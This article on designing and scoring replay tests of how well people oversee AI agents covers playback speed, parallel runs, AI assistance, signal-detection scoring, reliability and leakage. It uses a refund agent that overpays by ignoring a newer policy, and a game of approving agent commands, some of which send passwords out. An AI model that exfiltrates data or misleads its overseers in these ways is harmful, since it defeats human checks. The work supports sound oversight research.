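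Participants rated their understanding of the agent's decisions higher with Atlas (a median of 6.0, against 3.8) and their workload lower (8.8 on a 20-point scale, against 12.0). The standard workspace also included the complete transcript, so the rejected directions were there, but people had trouble finding them. This is promising for the refund run, where the crucial fact is that the agent found a newer policy and didn't open it.

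However, nobody checked whether the researchers had understood correctly, and Suh and colleagues say that the study doesn't establish that verification improved. After the Magentic-UI result, higher ratings alone are weak evidence. In one encouraging case from a later week of free use, a participant discovered from the tree that the agent had failed to retrieve the dataset for an experiment, although the chat summary had suggested that the experiment succeeded. A replay test could show whether the tree regularly has this effect, but it would have to use the same runs for everyone and the same probes in both displays. Using people's own research goals gave them a reason to care about the results, but it meant that no two people reviewed the same work.

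### Setting the playback speed

Agents write much faster than people read. Long and colleagues cite measurements of 34 to 47 tokens (words or parts of words) per second for coding agents, compared with about 5 for an average adult reader. An overseer watching live can read at most about a sixth of the text as the agent writes it, and can catch up only when the agent is waiting for a tool or a website.

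If the job is to watch live, the replay should keep the recorded speed and pauses. Removing the pauses makes the test harder than the job. At the recorded speed, the score depends partly on what people choose to read, as their awareness does at work. Slowing the replay until everyone can read everything instead tests whether they understand the log when they have enough time.

None of these studies compared playback speeds, but a tester could do so by showing the refund run to one group at the recorded speed and to another at half speed. If the half-speed group does much better, the company could shorten the display or make the agent pause before important steps. If both groups miss the newer policy equally often, giving people more time to read probably won't help.

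People who approve single actions or review finished runs usually set their own pace, so they should control the replay themselves.

### Running several replays at once

Many overseers supervise more than one agent. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers who regularly ran coding agents in parallel. Eight usually had three sessions open, and developers described failing to notice agents that had stalled or were waiting for an answer. Testing such overseers on one run at a time would probably overestimate how much they notice in their normal work.

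ParallelPilot gives developers a planning screen, a log for each agent and a dashboard that shows which agents need attention. Sixteen developers each had 20 minutes to complete six coding tasks in one project with ParallelPilot, and 20 minutes to complete six tasks in another project without it. The order of the two sessions and the project used with ParallelPilot varied across developers.

| | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
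|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| "I noticed when agents finished or needed me" (1 to 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling of control (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting agents, self-rated (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

The differences in the last two rows could easily be due to chance. Developers with the tool got more done and felt better informed, but they didn't feel much better able to correct an agent. This makes sense, because a dashboard can show that an agent is waiting without showing whether its work is right. The study didn't include reviewing or merging the code, so the 63% increase in speed is weak evidence of how well developers would have caught mistakes. A replay test of parallel work needs probes about the agents' mistakes as well as their progress.

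Developers in this study could decide how many agents to run. In a test, that would let people who struggle choose an easier version, so the tester should fix the number. For example, the tester could play three recorded runs side by side, including the refund run, then stop all three together, hide the screens and ask about each. The same overseers should also watch comparable runs one at a time. The difference between their scores in the two conditions is an estimate of how much divided attention reduces their awareness.

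It helps to record which run each overseer had open at each moment. An overseer who was looking at another run when the policy search results appeared may need a better alert, while one who had the results on screen may need to learn why the dates matter.

When replays run in parallel and one recorded agent asks for approval, its replay should pause until the overseer answers, while the others continue. If the overseer refuses, that replay has to end.

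### Setting a time limit

Shortening the time limit shifts the test from what people are able to find to what they check first. The last Magentic-UI study used a soft limit of five minutes per answer, after which a timer turned red. People took just under four minutes on average, so most probably didn't feel very rushed. The 20-minute limit in the ParallelPilot study may have been too long for six tasks. Fourteen of the 16 developers finished all six with the tool, and eight did without it. Some could have done more in the time they had left, so the difference in completed tasks might have been larger if there had been more tasks.

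A browser game from 2026 sets a much faster pace, giving players 60 seconds to approve or deny as many of a coding agent's commands as they can. Some commands are routine, while others would delete files or send passwords to a stranger's server. The creator's report, scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, covers more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions. The average player missed about a third of the threats. Players missed only 12% of the obviously destructive commands, but 35% of those that tried to access files outside the project, such as stored passwords.

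The threat players missed most often was the command "npm run analyze", which they approved 65% of the time. It looks like a routine request to analyse the project, but the agent's history, just above the prompt, showed that it would send data to an outside address. Players apparently didn't read the history. The refund overseer is in a similar position if the approval screen shows a plausible $40 and the newer policy appears only in the history.

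The game has serious limits as evidence about time pressure:

- Everyone had the same 60 seconds, so there is no group without time pressure for comparison.
- About 34% of the commands were threats, far more than people see at work, and players knew to expect them.
- The figures count plays, and one person could play many times. scalex.dev's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?*, the post that launched the game, mentions that a few players also submitted fake scores.
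- Some commands were ambiguous. Opening a particular settings file is dangerous only if the developer keeps passwords in it, and the game didn't tell players whether they did.

Players also missed more threats toward the end of a game. This might be due to fatigue, but scalex.dev points out that they may have been hurrying to fit in a few more commands. They improved over the first couple of commands, which is a good reason to leave the first run of a test session unscored.

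A tester can set a realistic time limit by measuring how long experienced overseers typically take in their ordinary work. Giving some participants the same runs with no limit would show how many missed errors are due to haste.

### Allowing outside tools

In the last Magentic-UI study, people could use a web browser freely, and many did the agent's task themselves, which the researchers suggest may have reduced the difference between the two displays. An overseer could likewise look up the refund policy and calculate $16 without reading any of the log. That is good oversight if they would do it at work, but unlimited tools can make people look more careful than they are. Several participants in the study said they wouldn't put in that much effort in everyday life, especially when little was at stake.

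The tester should provide the tools people use at work. Someone who reviews code should be able to run it, as Dissanayake and colleagues' participants could. For the refund run, the overseer needs a searchable copy of the company's policies and the customer's orders as they stood on the day of the run, because the live versions may have changed. Saving each search lets the tester distinguish people who followed the agent's work from people who redid it.

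The instructions should also state plainly what is forbidden. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) told people not to use outside help in one of the eight sets of questions in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. The other instructions they checked had no rule about searching the web, and they don't know how many people searched it.

### Adding an AI assistant

Shi and colleagues mainly studied another kind of help, advice from an AI model. Sampura Research led the October 2026 study, with one author at Stanford and another at the UK AI Security Institute. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI model was lying or an agent's plan was unsafe. Three people answered each question without help, three with one kind of help and three with another. The most common answer in each group of three counted as the group's answer.

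One kind of AI help had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet suggest up to three answers in random order, each with a short reason. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% without this help to 61.7% with it. But on questions that Sonnet got wrong on its own, the groups' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%.

These results are consistent because the help had opposite effects on different questions. Out of every 100 questions, Sonnet alone got about 35 wrong. Groups without help answered about 13 of those 35 correctly, and groups with help about 7. On the 65 questions that Sonnet got right, groups without help answered about 50 correctly, and groups with help about 55. The gain and the loss almost cancelled out, so the average didn't show that people with help were correcting about half as many of the model's errors.

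In the other kind of help, Google's Gemini broke each question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong when working alone fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Gemini was supposed to leave the uncertain parts to people, but in one set of questions about different cultures it filled in 96% of the answers, so people mostly reviewed its work rather than contributing their own.

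The study doesn't prove that the help caused these losses, because the researchers collected the three conditions separately and their records don't show that they assigned people at random. On the questions about unsafe agent plans, which are the closest to a replay test, groups without help correctly judged 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans, compared with 81.2% and 84.9% for groups with help. But all the answers without help came from only 11 people, so one or two unusually careful people could have made a large difference.

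An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues), had a less worrying result. People saw a model's two most likely answers to questions on which the model had low confidence, and their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. Most of the improvement came where the model was right, but people did no worse where it was wrong. The model might have done less damage here because the researchers chose low-confidence questions. But the model alone scored 37.7%, so people added almost nothing to its accuracy.

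A replay test with an AI assistant needs three scores: the overseer alone, the assistant alone, and the two together. The tester should assign people to the conditions at random and score the runs where the assistant is right separately from those where it is wrong. If overseers catch a refund error only when the assistant points it out, they aren't providing an independent check.

Writing the assistant's messages in advance ensures that everyone gets the same help. For the refund run, a misleading version could read, "The refund follows the late-delivery policy." Another could read, "The search found two late-delivery policies, and the agent opened the older one." Shi and colleagues consider the second approach promising because earlier research found that people relied on AI more appropriately when it gave evidence without a verdict. A chat assistant is closer to what many people use at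 work, but it may give each overseer different information, so the tester would have to save and check every conversation.

Every condition should also use the same answer form. In the set of questions about cultures, Shi and colleagues' program initially discarded 26% of the answers from people without help because they had typed them in unexpected formats. It discarded almost none from people with Gemini's help, whose form only accepted certain answers. This difference accounted for most of Gemini's apparent benefit on those questions until the researchers corrected it.

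### Paying participants

How testers pay participants can affect how suspicious the participants are. Long and colleagues paid developers $50 for an 80-minute session, and Shi and colleagues paid $15 for about an hour. With a fixed payment, participants earn nothing extra for careful work, and those working online can increase their hourly pay by rushing. This may not matter much for employees who take the test during working hours.

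A bonus gives people a reason to be careful, but one that rewards only the errors they catch encourages them to object to everything. In the browser game, 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. A fair bonus has to penalise both kinds of mistake. If approving a wrong payment costs an overseer M and blocking a correct one costs F, then blocking is the better choice when the probability p that the payment is wrong satisfies:

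p > F ÷ (F + M)

If missing an error and blocking a correct payment carry equal penalties, an overseer should block payments that are more likely wrong than right. If the penalty for missing an error is four times as large, they should block any payment with more than a 20% chance of being wrong. Two people who understand a run equally well will therefore make different decisions under different bonuses. The penalties should roughly match the costs of these mistakes at work and be the same for everyone in the test.

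For employees, the larger incentive may be how their manager uses the score. Someone who fears being blamed for a missed error may object far more often in the test than at work. The tester should tell people beforehand who will see their individual results and how the company will use them, and let them withdraw. If the purpose is to choose a display, managers don't need to see individual scores.

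## Scoring the answers

An overseer who answers six of the nine refund probes correctly scores 67%. This percentage is easy to understand, but it counts lucky guesses as knowledge and gives a trivial fact as much weight as a decisive one. It also poorly measures whether an overseer can tell faulty work from sound work or forecast an agent whose behavior varies.

### Correcting for guesses

Suppose the overseer knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses the rest, with a chance g of guessing right. The proportion correct, p, is then k + (1 − k)g, which rearranges to:

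k = (p − g) ÷ (1 − g)

With five options per probe, including "I can't tell from what I was shown", blind guessing gives g = 0.2, and a score of 67% becomes 58% after correction. But people rarely guess blindly. Someone who can rule out three options has an even chance of guessing right, so g = 0.5 and the same 67% becomes 33%. Tempting wrong options can also push g below 0.2, so it is better to estimate g from the scores of people who saw no log than from the number of options.

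*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) arrives at the same equation for a commercial test, still in development, of how well people work with an AI assistant. A candidate who can't do a task may submit the assistant's answer unread, so the assistant's own success rate replaces g. The same substitution applies to a replay test that allows an assistant. If the assistant alone answers 60% of the probes correctly, an overseer who scores 67% has supplied correct answers to only about a sixth of the probes the assistant would have got wrong.

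Guessing also makes each question less informative. In Peh and colleagues' model, where g is the chance of guessing correctly, a test needs (1 + g) ÷ (1 − g) times as many questions to be as precise as a test without guessing, for people who know about half the answers. That means 1.5 times as many with five options and three times as many with true-or-false questions.

If every probe has the same g, the correction doesn't change anyone's rank. It matters when the tester compares probes with different numbers of options. Some people will score below zero because the wrong options misled them. The tester should keep those negative scores in the average, since rounding them up to zero would make a group of pure guessers appear to know something.

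### Partial credit and importance

A tester could give half a point for partly correct answers, as Xu and colleagues did with their AI reader. If a probe asks for the amount still owed, an answer of $24 would get half a point because it misses only the earlier refund. An answer of $40 would also get half a point because it misses only the newer policy, even though anyone can copy that figure from the payment screen. It is safer to give credit only for complete answers, and to ask about the policy and the earlier refund in separate probes.

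Peh and colleagues also allow no partial credit within a learning objective, and they cap a candidate's result after a serious mistake, such as leaking private information, so that good work elsewhere can't make up for it. In a replay test, the separate result for the overseer's decision has much the same effect, because correct answers about the customer's name can't hide that the overseer approved a wrong payment.

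If some probes matter more than others, the tester can weight them:

score = sum of (weight × credit) ÷ sum of weights

Suppose three of the nine probes have a weight of 3 (the rate's source, whether the rate applies, and the amount owed) and the other six have a weight of 1. An overseer who misses only those three scores 6 ÷ 15, or 40%, while one who misses only three of the others scores 80%. Without weights, both score 67%. Because the choice of weights can double a score, the tester should fix them in advance and also publish the unweighted score.

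Weights can also correct for uneven sampling. Xu and colleagues asked about only some of the facts in each category, so they weighted each question by the number of eligible facts divided by the number asked about. When they also adjusted for oversampling the most important facts, the gap between the reports and the full record grew by only 0.9 points.

### Why one total is not enough

Each level needs its own score because a change can help one level and harm another. A display that lists every document the agent opened may raise level 1 scores but leave overseers less time to think about what comes next, so the total might not change. In Durso and colleagues' study of controllers, knowing more about the present and knowing more about the future were associated with opposite results.

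Failing and sound runs need separate scores because one kind usually outnumbers the other. If 80 of 100 runs are sound, an overseer who approves everything unread is right 80% of the time. Scoring only the failing runs would make Canale and Soulis's AI supervisors look equally vigilant, since Claude Haiku 5.5 stepped in on 61 of the 62 and GPT-6 Luna on all 62. But Luna also stepped in on 8 of the 25 sound runs, and Haiku on only one. An average can also hide opposite effects within one kind of question. In Shi and colleagues' study, AI help barely changed people's overall accuracy but halved the share of the model's errors they corrected.

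### Telling faulty work from sound work

An overseer can catch more faults just by objecting more often. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), a mathematical model of people working alongside automated checkers, fixes the false-alarm rate because otherwise rejecting everything would detect every error. Signal detection theory addresses this by measuring separately how well people tell two kinds of case apart and how readily they object. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, describes monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task.

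Suppose every case arouses some amount of suspicion in the overseer. For sound cases, suspicion follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For faulty cases, the curve has the same width but a higher average, d′ (pronounced "d prime"). The overseer objects whenever suspicion passes a threshold, t. The hit rate, H, is the share of faulty cases they object to, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of sound cases they object to.

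The function z converts a proportion into a distance on the bell curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A share F of the sound cases lies above the threshold, which means that t = −z(F). A share H of the faulty cases lies above it too, which means that t = d′ − z(H). Setting the two equal gives the overseer's sensitivity:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

A neutral threshold lies halfway between the two averages, at d′ ÷ 2. Bias, c, is the distance from that point to the actual threshold:

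c = t − d′ ÷ 2 = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A positive c means that the overseer is reluctant to object, and a negative c that they object readily.

A hypothetical overseer catches 18 of 30 faults and raises 6 false alarms in 30 sound cases, so H is 0.6 and F is 0.2. Then z(H) = 0.25 and z(F) = −0.84, which gives d′ ≈ 1.1 and c ≈ 0.29. The table compares this overseer with two others.

| Overseer | Faults caught, of 30 | False alarms, of 30 | Correct decisions | d′ | c |
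|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant to object | 18 | 6 | 70% | 1.1 | 0.29 |
| Quick to object | 24 | 12 | 70% | 1.1 | −0.29 |
| Objects to everything | 30 | 30 | 50% | 0 | −2.14 |

The quick objector catches six more faults than the reluctant one but is no better at telling faulty work from sound work. Clearer instructions about the consequences of each mistake might change how readily they object. To raise d′, they would need help seeing the difference between faulty and sound work, such as training or a better display.

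The overseer who objects to everything has H = F = 1, and z(1) is infinite. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to each count and 1 to each number of cases, which turns 30 out of 30 into 30.5 ÷ 31, or 0.984. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people could tell AI teammates from human ones, used this correction. The correction works best with equal numbers of faulty and sound cases. With 62 faulty and 25 sound cases, as in Canale and Soulis's set, objecting to everything would give a d′ of 0.34, even though the overseer had not told faulty cases from sound ones.

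Even 60 cases give only a rough estimate of one person's d′. The 95% interval for the reluctant overseer runs from about 0.4 to 1.8, so ranking individuals takes far more cases per person than comparing two large groups.

### When accuracy falls but ability doesn't

Accuracy can be misleading, as *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows in a study of AI overseers with no human participants. Five overseers judged restaurant recommendations that either met all of a customer's requirements or broke one. The researchers kept the recommendations and evidence the same but added increasingly elaborate accounts of how carefully the assistant had checked its work. Accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, which could suggest that the accounts made errors harder to spot.

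The overseers caught at least 99% of the errors throughout, but their false-alarm rate rose from 39% to 60%. Bias moved from −0.94 to −1.58, and d′ from 2.42 to 2.68. The rise in d′ means little, because once the hit rate reaches 100%, the exact value of d′ depends on the correction and the number of cases. The overseers had become more suspicious without becoming worse at detection. With equal numbers of good and bad recommendations, a detailed account was worth having only if a missed error did about 15 times as much harm as a false alarm.

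These figures come from a version of the task in which the reviews did not identify the restaurant they described. Labelling the reviews sharply reduced false alarms, but three of the five models still produced more false alarms as the accounts became more elaborate.

An objection can also be right for the wrong reason. An overseer might correctly reject the $40 refund but only because they mistakenly think the money is going to the wrong customer. Chen and colleagues therefore checked the reasons, and in 98% of the catches the AI overseer named the requirement that the recommendation broke. A tester should report this share beside d′ but calculate d′ from all objections. Otherwise, the hit rate would include only well-explained objections, while the false-alarm rate would include all of them.

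### The right amount of suspicion

The best bias depends on how common faults are as well as on what each mistake costs. In the standard rule that Peh and colleagues give, an overseer should object when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a faulty case as from a sound one. If correct decisions carry no extra reward or cost, then:

β = (share of sound cases ÷ share of faulty cases) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

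On the bell-curve model, the best c is the natural logarithm of β divided by d′. Suppose that missing a wrong refund is ten times as bad as blocking a correct one, and the overseer's d′ is 1.1. In a test where half the cases are faulty, β is 0.1 and the best c is about −2.1, which means objecting to nearly everything. At work, where perhaps one refund in 20 is wrong, β is 1.9 and the best c is about 0.6. A sensible overseer should therefore object much more readily in the test than at work, so the tester should not assume that the overseer's bias is the same in both.

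The same mathematics can also score answers to the probes. In *Quantitative Analysis of Situational Awareness (QUASA)*, McGuinness (2004) showed military personnel statements such as "A column of enemy tanks is now leaving the city" and asked whether each was true. Here a hit is accepting a true statement, so someone with a low threshold believes too readily, whereas in fault detection they object too readily. A replay tester could use statements such as "The policy the agent used applies to this order", but would need about twice as many of them as five-option probes.

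Edgar, Catherwood and colleagues (2018), in *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness (QASA)*, warn that d′ assumes two bell curves of similar width. They think the bell shape is usually reasonable but the equal width much less so, and they generally prefer measures that assume neither. Agent runs may well break the equal-width assumption, because faults range from glaring to nearly invisible and so probably arouse a wider range of suspicion than sound work does. Publishing the raw counts lets readers recalculate the scores another way.

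### Scoring forecasts

A question about what the agent will do next may have no single correct answer. Suppose the agent is re-run many times from the same cut point, and it e-mails the customer 70% of the time, rechecks the policies 20% of the time and hands the case to a person 10% of the time. The overseer is asked for the probability of each action and answers 50%, 30% and 20%.

The tester needs a proper scoring rule, one under which people get their best expected score by stating what they believe. Testers can easily choose an improper rule by mistake. For example, a rule that gives forecasters as many points as the probability they assigned to the actual outcome rewards exaggeration. Someone who believes the e-mail has a probability of 0.7 and the other two outcomes 0.2 and 0.1 can expect 0.54 points for saying so, but 0.70 for claiming to be certain of the e-mail.

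The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is proper. For each possible action, the tester subtracts the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if it didn't) from the forecast, squares the difference and adds up the results. Lower is better. If p stands for the true probabilities and q for the forecast, the expected score works out as:

expected score = sum of p(1 − p) + sum of (q − p)²

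The first sum measures the agent's unpredictability, which no forecaster can remove. Here it is 0.21 + 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.46. The second measures the forecaster's error, which for this overseer is 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.06.

| Forecast | Score if the agent e-mails | If it rechecks | If it hands over | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect: 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.14 | 1.14 | 1.34 | 0.46 |
| Overseer: 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.52 |
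| Equal guesses: ⅓ each | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Skill is the share of the possible improvement over equal guesses that the overseer achieves:

skill = (0.67 − 0.52) ÷ (0.67 − 0.46) ≈ 0.71

A more common version of skill compares forecasters with a score of zero, which they could get only by knowing exactly what the agent will do. The overseer gets only 0.22 on that version, mostly because the agent is unpredictable.

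The table also shows that a score based on one recorded continuation depends partly on chance. In 30% of recordings, the agent does something other than send the e-mail, and the perfect forecaster then scores worse than both the overseer and someone who gave every option the same probability. Chance largely evens out over many runs, but slowly. With one continuation per run, a tester would need about 165 runs like this one to have an 80% chance of detecting that the perfect forecaster is better than this overseer. Even many runs won't help if the tester chose them for how they ended.

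If several continuations are available, the tester should score the forecast against each one and average the results. Using five continuations cuts the noise by more than half. The tester should not treat the share of each outcome among those five as its true probability, because the agent might happen to send the e-mail in all five, and a perfect forecaster would then seem to have made an error. That apparent error would average 0.09, which is larger than this overseer's real error.

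It may still be better to add more runs than more continuations. When Canale and Soulis rescored their AI diagnosers with one continuation per correction instead of five, the models' scores changed by only 3.2 points on average. But they had kept only runs with stable outcomes, so the noise would probably be greater in runs with less stable outcomes.

### Confidence and speed

Asking people how sure they are of each answer shows whether they know when to check. McGuinness measures overconfidence as average confidence minus the proportion correct. An overseer who is 80% confident on average and right 60% of the time is overconfident by 20 points. McGuinness's own test used five confidence labels, from "very low" to "very high", which have to be converted to percentages for this calculation. The scale should start at the chance of guessing right, such as 20% with five options.

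A single average can again hide opposite errors, so it helps to draw a calibration curve by grouping answers with similar confidence and plotting how often each group was right. McGuinness reproduces one from a study of drivers who answered two-option questions, on topics such as their current speed, while receiving safety messages from an in-car system. Older drivers were slightly less accurate than younger ones but clearly more overconfident. A curve needs a lot of data, because a perfectly calibrated person who gives 20 answers with 80% confidence could easily get anywhere from about 60% to 95% of them right.

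The tester should compare confidence in right and wrong answers as well as checking calibration. An overseer who is 60% sure of everything and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but their confidence doesn't help in choosing which decisions to recheck. One of Chen and colleagues' AI overseers, Gemma 3 27B, had an average confidence of 91 when it correctly accepted a recommendation and 76 when it wrongly rejected one. For another, Qwen3-Next-80B, the figures were 94.9 and 94.4, so a company could not have used its confidence to find the false alarms.

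Correct answers per minute is a poor measure of an overseer because people can answer faster by checking less. Peh and colleagues report time separately, and only for candidates who reach the passing standard. Medians are better than averages for comparing response times between two displays because one long pause can distort an average. Testers should also compare times on the same probes. Otherwise, if reviewers with one display answer only the easy probes correctly, their correct answers will look fast.

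### Grading written answers

Graders need rules for scoring answers to open questions. Suppose an overseer writes that "something about the policy looks off" in the refund run. One grader might accept this as catching the fault, while another might require the answer to mention the newer policy. The tester should write down what counts as catching the fault before grading starts. When a new kind of answer appears, they can follow Peh and colleagues' procedure of making a ruling, adding it to the rules and applying it to every similar answer. For sound runs, the rules should separate reasonable questions, such as "I'd like to see the date on that policy", from false alarms, such as "do not pay, the policy is wrong".

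Two people should independently grade at least a sample of the answers, without knowing which display or training the overseer had. The two people who checked Xu and colleagues' AI grader agreed on 89% of 810 answers, with a kappa of 0.78, but only 74% of the time on whether a question required an exact detail such as a command. The researchers averaged the two grades instead of forcing a consensus, which is reasonable for group results. If the graders disagree about whether an individual overseer missed a fault, a third person should also grade the answer.

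AI models can grade far more answers than people can, but agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right. Chen and colleagues had two AI judges classify 934 reasons for rejecting correct recommendations, and two people classify 103 of them. Kappa was 0.89 between the AI judges and 0.87 between the people, but only 0.71 to 0.76 between the judges and the people. Both judges came from the same model family, so they may have shared some mistakes. Language models also tend to favour their own text, so if overseers may use an AI assistant, Peh and colleagues advise choosing a grader from a different model family. The tester should recheck an AI grader against people whenever its version changes.

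### Reliability

A score is reliable if a similar test would put people in much the same order. A simple way to estimate this is to split the runs into two halves, score everyone on each half and correlate the results. Each half is shorter than the real test, so the tester then adjusts the correlation with the Spearman–Brown formula. If a test has reliability ρ and the tester makes it k times as long, the new reliability is:

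kρ ÷ [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Canale and Soulis randomly split their 62 failed runs in half 2,000 times and ranked 13 AI models on each half. The two rankings correlated at 0.47 on average, or 0.62 after adjusting for the full set of 62. By the same adjustment formula, a reliability of 0.8 would take about 150 runs. They also calculated that reliably detecting a 10-point difference between two of the best models would take about 84 runs, and a 5-point difference about 337, since halving the difference roughly quadruples the runs needed. Human overseers may vary more or less than these models, so a tester needs a pilot with overseers to make the same calculation for them.

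Reliability can be low even when the questions are good. The leading models were close in ability, and test-takers who are nearly equal are hard to rank with any test. The same probes might easily separate new employees from experienced ones.

Testing an overseer twice gives another estimate of reliability. When Canale and Soulis gave GPT-6 Luna the same 62 failures again, its overall score fell from 37.1 to 33.5, but it chose the same step to correct in only 74% of the runs. The overall score can be fairly stable even when individual answers change, which is a reason not to judge an overseer on a single run. People would remember the runs from the first test, so their second test needs different runs of similar difficulty.

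### Many questions about few runs

The Spearman–Brown formula applies when the tester adds runs, but adding questions about the same runs raises reliability much less. An overseer who misses the newer policy will probably get several of the nine refund probes wrong for that one reason, so the nine answers are not independent. Peh and colleagues recommend treating several questions about one case as a single unit.

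A standard formula from survey research estimates how much information is left. If each run has m questions, and answers about the same run correlate at r, then:

effective number of questions = total number ÷ [1 + (m − 1)r]

If r is 0.3, then 90 questions spread over 10 runs, nine to a run, give about as much information as 26 independent questions. The same 90 questions spread over 30 runs, three to a run, give about as much as 56. With only 10 runs, the effective number cannot exceed about 33, however many questions the tester writes.

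Xu and colleagues' results show the effect in real data from AI readers. They asked 4,799 questions but took them from only 37 tasks. To estimate the uncertainty, they repeatedly drew 37 whole tasks at random, allowing repeats, and recalculated the gap between the reports and the full record each time. The resulting interval ran from 37.3 to 43.8 points, a width of 6.5 points, compared with roughly 3 if the questions had been independent. By this rough estimate, the 4,799 questions gave about as much precision as 900 independent ones, although the uneven weights account for some of the difference.

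In a test of people, answers cluster by overseer as well as by run, because some people are better than others and some runs are harder. The analysis should allow for both. A common choice is a mixed-effects logistic regression:

log-odds of a correct answer = baseline + effect of the display + person's ability + ease of the run

The tester can also let the display's effect vary between people and between runs, since a new display may help with long runs but not short ones. Two cut points in the same run still count as one run. For a small test, it is simpler to give each person one score per run instead of treating each probe as a separate observation.

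Resampling only the participants estimates how the result might change with other overseers reading the same runs, but it can't show whether the result would hold for other runs. Chen and colleagues had 4,551 judgements but only 19 tasks, so they used the task as the unit of analysis. They also repeated the analysis 19 times, leaving out one task each time, and their main results always held. A replay test with only three runs can't pass this check convincingly, even with a thousand participants.

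## Finding and closing leaks

Leakage is any way to get the correct answer without following the run up to the cut point. For example, an overseer may correctly answer that the pending refund is wrong because the recording's file name is "refund_failed_07", and earn the same point as someone who noticed a second policy in the search results at step 9. Leakage makes people look more aware than they are. It can also distort comparisons between displays, since a display that happens to include the file name will seem to improve awareness.

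### Ten common leaks

| Leak | How it could give away the refund run | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome | A colleague who has taken the test mentions that the agent overpays | Give people who work together different runs |
| Run length or a progress bar | The bar stands at 95% before step 57, so the agent has no time left to recheck the policies | Hide the bar and the total number of steps |
| File names and timestamps | The recording is in a folder called "failures", or its last entry is dated three days after the rest | Use neutral names and show only the time since the run began |
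| Later edits to the log | Someone has since added "superseded" to the older policy's title | Show every document as it stood during the run |
| The agent's identity | All the failing runs come from one agent with a recognisable style | Take failing and sound runs from the same agents |
| The proportion of failures | The overseer knows that 10 of the 20 runs are faulty and has already found 10 | Decide at random whether each run will be faulty, and don't announce the proportion |
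| Cut points only before trouble | The pause itself is a warning | Stop at uneventful moments too |
| Earlier questions | A question about the policy's date reveals that the date matters | Ask open questions first, and use a different kind of failure in the next run |
| Prior exposure | The overseer has read the run in a public collection | Record new runs and keep them private |
| Outside AI help | The overseer pastes the log into a chatbot | Forbid it, or give everyone the same assistant and report the result separately |

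Overseers should use some of this information at work, such as knowing from experience that one agent often confuses policies. A pattern is a leak when it exists only because of how the tester chose the runs. An overseer who learns from the test that "the chatty agent is always wrong" will be misled at work if that agent is usually right there.

### Hindsight bias

Knowing the outcome gives away the answers to the prediction questions and also changes what people think they could have known beforehand. This second effect is called hindsight bias, and the best-known evidence for it is three experiments in Fischhoff's 1975 paper *Hindsight ≠ foresight*.

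In the first experiment, students in Israel read a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. From this account, they estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read a sentence saying how the event ended. Each of these groups was given a different outcome, so most of them read a false ending. Students who read no ending gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, with 24 such comparisons. In all 24, students who were told an outcome rated it as more likely than students who read no ending, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

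In the second experiment, 80 students read an ending but were asked to answer as if they didn't know it. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points higher than people who had not known it. In the third, 94 students were asked to guess other students' answers, and those who knew an ending rated it 8.7 points higher than those who did not. Neither figure was significantly smaller than the original 10.8, so asking people to set the outcome aside barely helped.

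The ending also changed which facts seemed important. One sentence in the account said that the British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. On a seven-point scale, students rated its relevance at 4.28 with no ending, 5.78 after a British victory and 4.11 after a Gurkha victory. Similarly, a tester who knows that the refund agent overpaid will see the policy search at step 9 as the obvious thing to ask about, and may think anyone who missed it was careless.

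FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one successful replication of Fischhoff's work and two failures. The success, a 2021 study of 890 people, found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. One of the failures, Seda and colleagues' *Hindsight Bias* (2025), repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, although pooling all the comparisons gave a small effect of 0.12. The size of the effect seems to depend heavily on the people and the task, so a tester should not assume it will be about 10 points.

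Physicians judging medical care do something closer to what graders do, and studies of them find large effects. In *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024) had 191 Dutch physicians judge the care in four written cases, each randomly given a good outcome, a bad outcome or no stated outcome. For a patient with abdominal pain, 84% of physicians called the care adequate when told no outcome, 88% when told the patient did well and 44% when told the patient did badly. Those told of the bad outcome also put its probability at 32%, compared with 15% among those told no outcome. In a headache case with excellent care, the outcome made no significant difference. The effect may therefore be weaker when the quality of the work is clear, but graders are needed mostly for answers whose quality is open to dispute.

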